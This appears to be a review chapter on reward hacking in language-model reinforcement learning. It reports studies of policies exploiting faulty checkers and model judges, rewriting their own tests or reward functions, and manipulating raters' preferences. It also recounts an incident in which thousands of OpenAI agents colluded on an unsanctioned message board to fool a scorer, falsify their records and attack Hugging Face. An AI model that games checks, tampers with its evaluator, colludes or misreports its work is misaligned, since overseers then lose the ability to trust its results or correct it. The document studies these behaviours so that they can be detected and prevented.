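A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. In the earlier group of eight, the advantage was about 1.7 for a correct response and −0.6 for an incorrect one, so a trigger that appeared in one correct and one incorrect response would have a conditional advantage of about 0.6.

The researchers looked for three-token sequences (tokens are the words or word fragments that a model processes) in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. They trained a separate policy for each of about 60 sequences, half with a positive conditional advantage and half with a negative one, using a checker that passed any response containing the sequence. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

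| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Less frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage became rarer during training and did little harm. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause plateaus even when they were less common, because reinforcing correct answers also reinforced the triggers.

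The simple model above can explain why such a trigger fails to take over when honest work improves quickly, but not why it becomes rarer. Egashira and colleagues attribute the decline to the trigger's lack of support from the true reward. Training may have reinforced correct answers worded without the trigger, which made the trigger less frequent. Even the less common triggers in this experiment appeared in about one response in twenty, so much rarer ones may not follow the same pattern.

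How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" triggered a false pass only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, though progress was much slower. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the flaw, and performance was close to that under a correct checker. This fits the simple model, in which a trigger that passes half the time does better than honest attempts that succeed 30% of the time but worse than those that succeed 60% of the time.

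Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker every tenth step turned plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse with "python" took one every second step. In most cases, the false positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker passed everything, and from then on the policy learned only from the steps with the correct checker. A policy can therefore perform well and still use the trigger.

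### How much random noise training can tolerate

The case for tolerating random noise comes partly from code generation. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and evaluated it on 90 others, each with three unit tests. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem. With probability p, software inverted the test results of the whole group, and it made a new random decision each time the problem came up. The researchers averaged two evaluations late in training and compared them with runs without noise, using four to six runs for each of these noise rates:

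| Noise rate p | Average score | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

At error rates up to 20%, the estimated losses are small, but the intervals include losses of about three points. The intervals reflect only the variation between training runs, since every run used the same 90 problems. At 50%, the runs differed so much that the interval extends beyond the range of possible scores.

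This type of noise is unusually mild. Inverting every result in a group reverses every advantage, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the correct one. At 20% noise, the average advantage keeps its correct sign and 60% of its size. Flips that affect programs individually have the same effect on each program's expected reward, but they also scramble the ranking within the group. At a rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues obtained a best score of 0.891 with whole-group inversion, 0.864 when they inverted all results of randomly chosen programs, and 0.854 when they flipped individual test results, compared with 0.900 without noise. The last two kinds of noise had only two runs each. In all of these experiments, the penalty for failing to produce a code block had no noise, so even the 50% condition contained some accurate feedback.

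In other experiments, random noise lowered the final result considerably. OLMo's arithmetic score dropped from 93.5% to 80.0% when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Training stopped after 500 steps, so it is unclear whether more would have closed the gap. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and no clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. In work by Lv and colleagues, one Qwen model scored 72.0% on a math test after training with flipped rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. The bracket was 0.4 in that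 run, so the simple theory predicted slower learning, not collapse.

A penalty for moving away from the reference model can make the harm from random errors permanent. With a penalty of strength τ, the best policy under the standard objective produces each behaviour in proportion to its share in the reference model times e^(reward/τ). Suppose honest and worthless attempts start with equal shares and τ = 0.1. If honest attempts earn 0.30 more reward, they end at odds of e^3, or 95% of outputs. Random flips at a rate of 20% reduce that gap to 0.18, so honest attempts end at odds of e^1.8, or 86%, and further training would not change that. Methods that correct for known error rates try to restore the original gap.

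A policy can improve under noisy rewards without learning from them. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points on correct ones. When rewards are unrelated to correctness, the bracket is zero, so the formula predicts no progress. Researchers disagree about whether the model improved because clipping amplified useful habits it already had or because it had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems. The disagreement matters for other results too, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Most of these studies worked on mathematics, and few trained policies with more than 32 billion parameters.

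### Policies that learned to fool model judges

Egashira and colleagues planted their triggers, but policies have also found flaws that nobody put there. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered such a flaw when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was supposed to compare each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of outputs became "Thought Process:".

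Zhao and colleagues then tested such openers on other judges. On one set of questions, the original judge accepted the response "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4. These rates describe a generation of judges that is now old. In 20 training runs against a different judge, *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) recorded 13,190 false positives, of which 11,594 were empty outputs.

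A checker that is more accurate on a fixed test can still be exploited during training. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to give a second opinion whenever a rule-based checker rejected an answer. After they fine-tuned the model, 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%, and it accepted 62% of correct answers, up from 49%. But after about 450 iterations of training a policy with this checker, the checker's reward rose far above the reward GPT-4o gave the same responses. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or long strings of gibberish, and training eventually collapsed. The policy's best average score on mathematics tests was 55.6, compared with 57.3 for a policy trained with the same checker model before fine-tuning.

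Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even though this judge correctly accepted more than 90% of the results that deserved to pass. Inverting 40% of groups at random did less damage than the smaller judge, with an average best score of 0.817. The smaller judge's rewards rose while true performance fell, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting it. The researchers did not claim to have identified the mechanism, because they had only one run per judge and no direct evidence of a trigger.

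A more controlled experiment shows how long such exploitation can take to appear. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave each response a normal score from a model judge and added 0.5 if it contained a particular feature. The four features were specific words, a certain format, blessing phrases and self-praise. They tested each feature in one run on instruction following and one on health questions. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the health run that rewarded self-praise, the policy's score on a test of health questions fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 at the end. Training without the bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4.

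Features that occurred more often in successful responses early in training tended to be exploited sooner. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if a feature is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. For instruction following, the ratio was 1.09 for specific words, where exploitation began at step 116, and 0.53 for self-praise, where it began at step 478. This resembles the arithmetic result, where correct answers helped spread triggers with a positive conditional advantage, but six exploited runs are too few to establish a general rule.

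In ordinary training, nobody knows a judge's flaws in advance, so researchers need another way to notice exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares scores from the training judge with scores from a stronger judge every 20 steps. If one judge is always more lenient by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a growing gap suggests that the policy is catering to the training judge. The gap may not reveal exploitation if the policy also fools the stronger judge. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Yixin Liu and colleagues in which policies trained against reasoning models did this.

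### Systematic errors that policies did not exploit

A policy cannot exploit a flaw if it never produces the output that triggers it. When Egashira and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model with the "python" checker, the model never wrote the word, so the false positive rate stayed at zero and training proceeded as if the checker were correct. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar reason why the policy did not exploit two of their bonuses, one for blessing phrases in instruction following and one for a special format in health answers. Both may have been too rare in those settings for the policy to discover in the time available.

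Some triggers are also hard to produce on purpose. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that passed any response within a certain length range. In most runs, the false positive rate stayed below 30% and training only slowed down. The rate rose higher when the range was wide or lay around 300 tokens, close to the length the policy would have settled on anyway. Wang and colleagues found that their policy could produce the rewarded format only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In the run where it exploited the format bonus, the behaviour spread more slowly than in the other five.

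Chance may also affect whether a policy exploits its checker. In attack tests by Huang and colleagues, the original version of their checker model accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time, and the fine-tuned version 29.5%. Only the policy trained with the fine-tuned version exploited its checker. The small difference between these rates does not explain why, and a longer run might have ended differently.

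Other false positives raise the reward only on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that in a study by Zhang, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and the number of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. An incorrect program that passes a weak test for one problem probably gives the policy nothing it can reuse on the next, whereas a policy that can rewrite the tests could pass them all.

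Errors confined to particular tasks can still teach a policy wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The policy had no general exploit to learn, but each wrong reference consistently rewarded the same wrong answer.

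## Tampering with the channel that delivers reward

A policy can raise its observed reward by doing better work or by changing the process that scores the work. Training uses only the resulting reward, so it reinforces both.

### Two paths from action to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use the arrow diagrams mentioned earlier, which they call causal influence diagrams, to work out when an agent could gain from such changes. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else that matters, such as the state of the world. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to one of its rewards.

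In the usual description of reinforcement learning, the action A₁ affects the next state S₂, which determines the reward R₂. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add a circle for the parameters of the reward function, Θ, because the function is typically a program on a nearby computer and its parameters can change. The observed reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ). The true reward is R(Sₜ; Θ\*), where Θ\* stands for the parameters the designers intended. The first action can now affect the reward along two paths:

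A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The agent can raise its reward by changing the world or by changing the parameters the program uses to score the world. Users usually care about the world and not the parameters, so they benefit only from the first method. The second can bring the agent more reward, because a change to the parameters may last and raise every later reward too.

A path in the diagram shows only that an influence is possible, so the diagram can rule out a gain from tampering but cannot establish one. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state has nothing to gain from changing it.

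In the grid of rocks and diamonds described earlier, the agent can push both kinds of object around, and at each step it receives

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds, so the intended parameters are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the program starts with the two values reversed. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both. The grid also has two tiles that each switch one parameter between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can push all of them into the goal area:

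| What the agent does | Θ_diamond, Θ_rock | Observed reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the user and gathers the diamond | +1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and gathers the rocks | −1, +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, switches the diamond parameter and gathers everything | +1, +1 | 3 | −1 |

If enough steps remain to make up for the detour, an agent that maximises observed reward will set both parameters to +1 and gather everything. The diamond ends up in the goal area, as intended, but the true reward is negative.

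One proposed remedy is to have the agent evaluate its predicted future with its current reward function, so that changing the function no longer makes the future look better. But the agent's later actions will follow whatever function is in force at that time, so an agent that plans for this has a reason to protect its current function, even a mistaken one. In the example, it avoids both the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its current function will also guide its later actions, it no longer has that reason. It doesn't avoid the user, who corrects the parameters, and it gathers diamonds as intended. However, such an agent also has no reason to protect a correct reward function from accidents. The result also requires that the parameters affect the world only through the agent's actions, which isn't the case if other people can inspect them and respond.

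### Tampering with inputs and training data

An agent can also change the reward function's input without changing the function itself. In a second version of the grid, the agent and the reward function both receive a view of only four tiles near the agent. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to this view, and the diamond stays in place as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent can fill all four positions with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area, where the reward function counts them as real.

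The path now runs from the action to the relationship between world and observation, then to the observation, and then to the reward. Protecting the program and its parameters does not block this path. If the agent uses the same camera as the reward function, it has a natural deterrent against tampering, because the fake pictures also hide things it needs to see. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent loses no information by tampering with it, so the incentive is stronger.

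When developers fit the reward function to human feedback, the agent may be able to influence the feedback data. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives updates from its manufacturer and writes itself an update that gives it the maximum reward. They treat this as a way of tampering with the reward function, because the corrupted data changes the function.

An agent could instead try to maximise the intended reward directly and use people's feedback only as evidence about it. Feedback would then be useful to the agent only for the information it gave about the intended reward, whether or not it was favourable. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that this could still go wrong, for example if the agent forcefully interrogated the user. The designers also have to supply an accurate model of how feedback relates to what people want, because the agent never observes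 the true reward and so cannot learn the model from data. The usual models don't describe feedback that the agent has tampered with.

### Simulated agents that can move their own rewards

Ordinary simulators cannot test this because they send the reward straight to the learning algorithm. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated 3D world in which all feedback must pass through physical objects called registers. The main type is a pair of blocks whose distance apart along one axis represents a number.

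Suppose the base block is at 0 and the current reward is 1, so the software places the second block at 1. If the agent pushes the second block to 50, it reads a reward of 50 until the software next updates the register. If it moves the base block to −50 instead, the software still places the second block relative to the base's original position. The agent then reads a reward of 51, and every later reward is also 50 too high. The first change is like a momentary lapse in an evaluator's judgement, and the second is like a lasting change in the evaluator's preferences.

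Kumar and colleagues describe the same structure mathematically as a Corrupt Feedback Markov decision process (CFMDP), which extends an earlier model of corrupted rewards to other kinds of feedback. In state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ and may also send a query Kₜ, such as a question about a possible action. The feedback provider's true answer is

Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ),

but the agent receives

D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁).

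The agent's designer chooses the feedback function δ, which may return a reward, a demonstration or advice. The environment determines the corruption function c. Since c depends on the state after the action, the agent can influence its feedback by moving to a state where c changes it. A separate true reward r(Sₜ, Aₜ), which the agent never sees, measures performance. In REALab, c follows from the simulated physics of the blocks, so nobody has to write it down.

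The test task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. Three kinds of agents learned from different feedback:

- One agent received the current reward through a register. It went straight to the registers and carried them away, ignoring the apples.
- Another received demonstrations, in the form of the action that a competent policy would take, and learned to copy them. It collected apples somewhat less well than the demonstrator and left the registers alone.
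- A third received advice about the long-term value of each possible action and always chose the action with the highest value. It mostly collected apples, but when an apple brought it next to a register, it picked the register up and carried it.

The last agent maximised the advice at each step separately, so it had no reason to cross the room to tamper later. It still tampered whenever its next action could change the reading.

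REALab provides two measurements, the true return and the difference between the value written to a register and the value later read from it. The second also picks up accidents, such as an exploring agent knocking over a block. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing both measurements with those of a baseline agent. Their descriptions of the three agents are qualitative and come from one simple task. In several experiments, they also had to adjust the distance between registers and apples, because agents never learned that tampering was possible if the registers were too far away.

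### Language models with access to their evaluator

Denison and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with language models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained models on a series of environments that the models could game, starting with easy cases such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and moving on to more serious ones. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that some models went on to rewrite their own reward function, although no earlier environment had trained them to do so. This happened in less than 1% of trials in environments held out from training. Neither retraining the models not to game the environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

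Uuk and colleagues also graded the study on whether it measured the intended behaviour, covered its full range and would generalise to other settings. They chose "proceed with caution", the middle of three grades, for each criterion. They judged the overall evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Their main reservation is that the curriculum may not resemble anything in ordinary training. The experiment therefore showed that such generalisation was possible in the models of its time, but not how often it would occur without the curriculum.

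In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used no curriculum. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models also had write access to the function that ran the tests, but the prompts contained no instruction to use that access.

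Training went through three phases, which appeared with both models and all five random seeds:

1. From the first step, many responses rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed. The new tests still checked the solution, and the model's own solution did not pass them.
2. After about 10 steps, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems. They rarely succeeded.
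3. After about 25 steps, the rewriting returned in a different form. The new tests could no longer fail, and this strategy dominated the rest of training.

The reward rule helps explain the sequence. A failed rewrite earned at most 0.5, the same as an incorrect solution that compiled, so training at first favoured correct solutions. But a policy whose code always compiles and solves 15% of the problems averages only 0.5 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.95, while a rewrite that always works earns 3.5. Once some responses contained such rewrites, a policy that tried to solve the problems honestly could match their reward only by being correct every time.

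Wu and Tang tested whether the scarcity of honest reward caused the return to tampering. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them and never reached the third phase, but Llama, which solved fewer, still reached it. They also limited how many correct responses per step could contribute to the update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the second phase became shorter and successful tampering began earlier in both models. This is stronger evidence than the change in difficulty because the problems and the access stayed the same.

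### Penalising tampering through the model's activations

Wu and Tang's mitigation uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In each pair, one sentence expressed the intention to take an illegitimate shortcut and the other the intention to do the task properly. They averaged the difference between the two sentences' activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. The further a response's activations lie in this direction, the higher its shortcut score.

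A response that tampers has a higher score than one that doesn't in about 97% of pairs. Comparable scores for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance, at 51% to 57%. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked tampering less closely. Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent tampering mainly as an opportunistic shortcut.

During training, they converted each shortcut score into z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the group's average. In the more effective version of the method, a response with z above zero had its reward r replaced by

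r × (1 − α σ(z)),

where σ is the same function as in the model of evaluators' choices and α sets the strength of the penalty. All other responses kept their reward.

When z = 1, the reward for a successful rewrite falls from 3.5 to about 0.94 with α = 1, which is still more than the 0.5 for an incorrect honest attempt. With α = 2, it falls to about −1.6, which is less. This fits Wu and Tang's results for Phi, where the tampering rate was 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2.

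They compared this with an additive version that subtracts a fixed multiple of z, with blocking the shortcut direction while the model writes, and with a penalty based on another language model's judgement of whether a response exploits the evaluator. They measured tampering on test problems with write access, and the share of problems solved without it, so tampering could not inflate the second figure. All figures are percentages:

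| Training condition | Phi: tampered | Phi: solved | Llama: tampered | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access, no mitigation | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Shortcut direction blocked | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Additive penalty | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No write access, no mitigation | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

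The multiplicative penalty also lowered the tampering rate in two Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning, from 79.0% to 18.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% for Qwen3-8B.

With α = 2, the formula also takes away the whole reward, or more, from any honest response with an above-average shortcut score. This did little harm when the models had no write access, and Phi still solved 15.0% of the problems. When no response tampers, the penalty probably falls on responses more or less at random, so it resembles a checker with many random false negatives.

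A larger uncertainty is whether the shortcut score remains informative when training penalises it. A policy could reduce the penalty by tampering less, or by tampering in a way that scores lower. Wu and Tang found that the direction hardly changed during ordinary training, with or without write access, but they did not check models trained with the penalty. The tampering that remained, between 15% and 25% of test responses across the four models, is consistent with either explanation.

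### Recent cases from frontier systems

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents tried to deceive or alter the scorer of a test, though no researcher had set this up as an experiment. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a given vulnerability in a program and submit a piece of data as proof. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, describes what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

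OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Some agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, because nobody could exploit the program through the specified vulnerability. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

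Within hours, they had a general way to produce the required proof without doing the tasks. Judging by their written reasoning, they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject proofs obtained this way. They therefore worked together on three approaches: replacing the programs they had to exploit, falsifying the records of their own actions, and interfering with the grading. The first two target the scorer's inputs, and the third targets the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, so the proof alone would have passed.

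About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had earlier said that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR found that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked. A co-investigator's summary (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the search for solutions as a less common reason.

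The agents had limited success in falsifying the records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, some entries misrepresented what an agent had done, but these were small tests that a reader could easily notice. The investigators did not see any agent alter the original transcripts afterward. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. An internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

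Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation but could redact non-public information. The investigators state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

The impossible tasks resemble Wu and Tang's hard problems, since honest work earned little or nothing in both cases. However, Wu and Tang varied how much reward honest work could earn and observed the effect, whereas the investigators could only observe which agents began to cheat. The incident shows that agents will try to tamper with a scorer, but because it happened during an evaluation, it does not show that training reinforced the attempts. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned message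 boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover this.

Cheating also made it hard to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had tested in the same way. The estimate depends heavily on how these attempts count:

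| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust, partly because the test has few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or more. Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks without any data. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve publication of the evaluation, though METR states that their review did not change its conclusions.

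Not all of this cheating was tampering. In one example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer, without changing the scorer. But the gap between 11 and 270 hours shows how much undetected cheating can matter. A training process that missed these attempts would record them as successes and reinforce them.

### Would restricting access be enough?

Denying a policy access to its evaluator prevents it from rewriting the evaluator. Wu and Tang's results are good evidence for this remedy. Models trained without write access solved more problems than models trained with write access and any of the mitigations. They also tampered in only about 2% of responses when later given write access. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their method. Kumar and colleagues regard many current uses of reinforcement learning as secure because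 the machines that calculate rewards are separate from the simulation or the robot's workspace.

Separation is harder when the evaluator is part of the task, as when an assistant has to talk to the user who rates it. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a trading firm and receives reward for its profits. The firm holds assets that are difficult to value, and the system subtly changes how the firm calculates their worth. The owners may believe they have a million dollars in assets that would sell for ten dollars. Regularly selling everything would expose the error but would be expensive, and the system needs access to the accounts to do its job. Restricting access to the reward program also does not stop an agent from putting fake diamonds in front of the camera.

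Restrictions can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do not expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer designs that remove the gain from tampering. Some proposals of this kind have people give feedback on hypothetical behaviour, and decoupled approval is a related idea. These designs also rely on assumptions, so they do not remove the need to stop agents from editing test programs. Restricting access is the obvious first step for code with fixed tests, but it can protect only part of the channel when a system works with its evaluators every day.

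### How far the artificial tests can be trusted

Most of the controlled evidence comes from situations that researchers designed to make tampering possible. REALab's registers are a crude substitute for people, Denison and colleagues used a special curriculum, and Wu and Tang state that direct write access is not typical of production systems. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of several kinds of dangerous behaviour and found none with high external validity. They also note that their selection favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking positive results.

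This is a good reason not to treat the measured rates as forecasts. The 99.9% rate for Phi comes from a small model given hard problems and an unprotected evaluator, and the rates below 1% in Denison and colleagues' study come from older models after an unusual course of training. The experiments are better evidence about what causes tampering. Tampering began sooner when Wu and Tang reduced the honest reward and kept everything else the same, a comparison made possible by the artificial setting.

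REALab can also make a method look safer than it is, because its agents have fewer ways to tamper than a real system would and can complete their tasks without noticing the registers. Kumar and colleagues conclude that developers should be very wary of a method that fails in REALab, but that success there does not establish that a method is safe elsewhere.

The July incident answers part of the objection, because nobody designed that environment to invite tampering with the scorer. Uuk and colleagues' assessment doesn't cover it, since it only includes systems available up to mid-2025. The Decoder also reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, though some of these may not have involved a scorer. But such cases come to light because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often agents tamper in ordinary use. The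 July tasks were also partly impossible, and most of the activity came from one unusually persistent model.

Better safeguards could make it harder to determine how often models misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and an evaluation before release could not settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

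## Steering the people who give approval

Developers can keep a policy away from its test files, but not from a human rater, who has to read its responses to judge them. Every response can therefore act on the rater's tastes, beliefs and moods, which are part of the feedback channel.

A policy can win undeserved approval by catering to a person's existing taste for agreement. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister may give a thumbs-up to any answer that takes their side. The policy can also create a false belief about its work, for example by claiming to have booked a flight when the booking failed. Or it can change what the person wants or how strictly they judge, so that they rate later responses higher than they once would have.

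Flattering a rater who likes agreement and lying to a user about a booking both exploit the rater as they are, whereas changing the rater's standards is interference. The difference affects which remedies work. A rater who doesn't favor agreement would not reward flattery, and a user who rates the booking after reaching the airport will know about the lie. But asking again later makes things worse if the policy has changed the person's standards in the meantime.

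### When the user's standard moves

Suppose an assistant picks one article a week for a user, who rates it from 0 to 10. At first the user gives careful reports 6 and angry opinion pieces 4. Reading one angry piece changes the user's taste for good, though only after that week's rating. From then on, angry pieces get 10 and careful reports get 3. Over two weeks, the assistant has four plans:

| Plan | Ratings the user gives | Total by the original taste | Total by the changed taste |
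|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Careful, angry | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Angry, careful | 4 + 3 = 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Angry, angry | 4 + 10 = 14 | 8 | 20 |

An assistant that maximises total ratings picks two angry pieces and collects 14 points instead of 12. Every rating was sincere and nobody altered the records, but by the user's original taste, those two weeks are worth 8 points instead of 12.

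Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model for such cases. Besides the state of the world, s, it contains the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions, a, can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, so designers have to choose which one to apply to each event. Adding up ratings as the person gives them amounts to maximising

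Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where θₜ is the person's cognitive state at time t. Recommender systems that learn from clicks implicitly do this.

Carroll and colleagues prove that this objective favours influence under fairly broad conditions. Their theorem concerns a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the original one after changing to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the planning horizon is long enough. In the example, an angry piece loses 2 points in the first week and gains 4 in every later week.

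A system that optimized only the current week's rating would choose the careful report, but this protection depends on when the user gives the rating. If they rated the angry piece after it had changed their taste, it would score 10 and win in the first week. Carroll and colleagues regard standard RLHF as similar to this case, because people judge a response after reading it. No choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people, and a short one also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement at first but later erodes trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

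### Whose standard should count

The original taste looks like the right standard for the article example, because the assistant produced the later one. But a system that always serves a person's initial standard can keep them from changing it. If a user starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by that standard keeps supplying conspiracy theories and steers the user back if they begin to change their mind.

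An assistant that serves the initial standard may still change the person's preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he needs encouragement to pursue it. Once he is a poet, he hates it. By his initial standard, the assistant should persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he is then unhappy at every step.

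The numbers in the table would also fit a user who learns to love difficult novels (in place of the angry pieces) and comes to find thrillers thin (in place of the careful reports). Most people would call that an education. Carroll and colleagues point out that the formal structure of a problem may not determine which standard is correct. Someone has to judge how the change came about, which the ratings don't record.

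They compare eight objectives, including the standard the person would have had without the system and one "privileged" standard chosen by the designers. In at least some settings, each objective either permits objectionable influence or is so cautious that the system can do almost nothing. The most cautious one accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as having no system under every standard the person might come to hold. If the user in the example would have read the careful reports anyway, any plan with an angry piece scores below 12 by the user's original taste. The rule therefore allows the assistant only to leave the user alone, and it also forbids the difficult novels.

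The original standard is still a sensible default for measuring corruption, because the replacement test starts with evaluators as they were before the policy acted. It is less suitable as an assistant's goal, because it excludes anything the person later learns to value.

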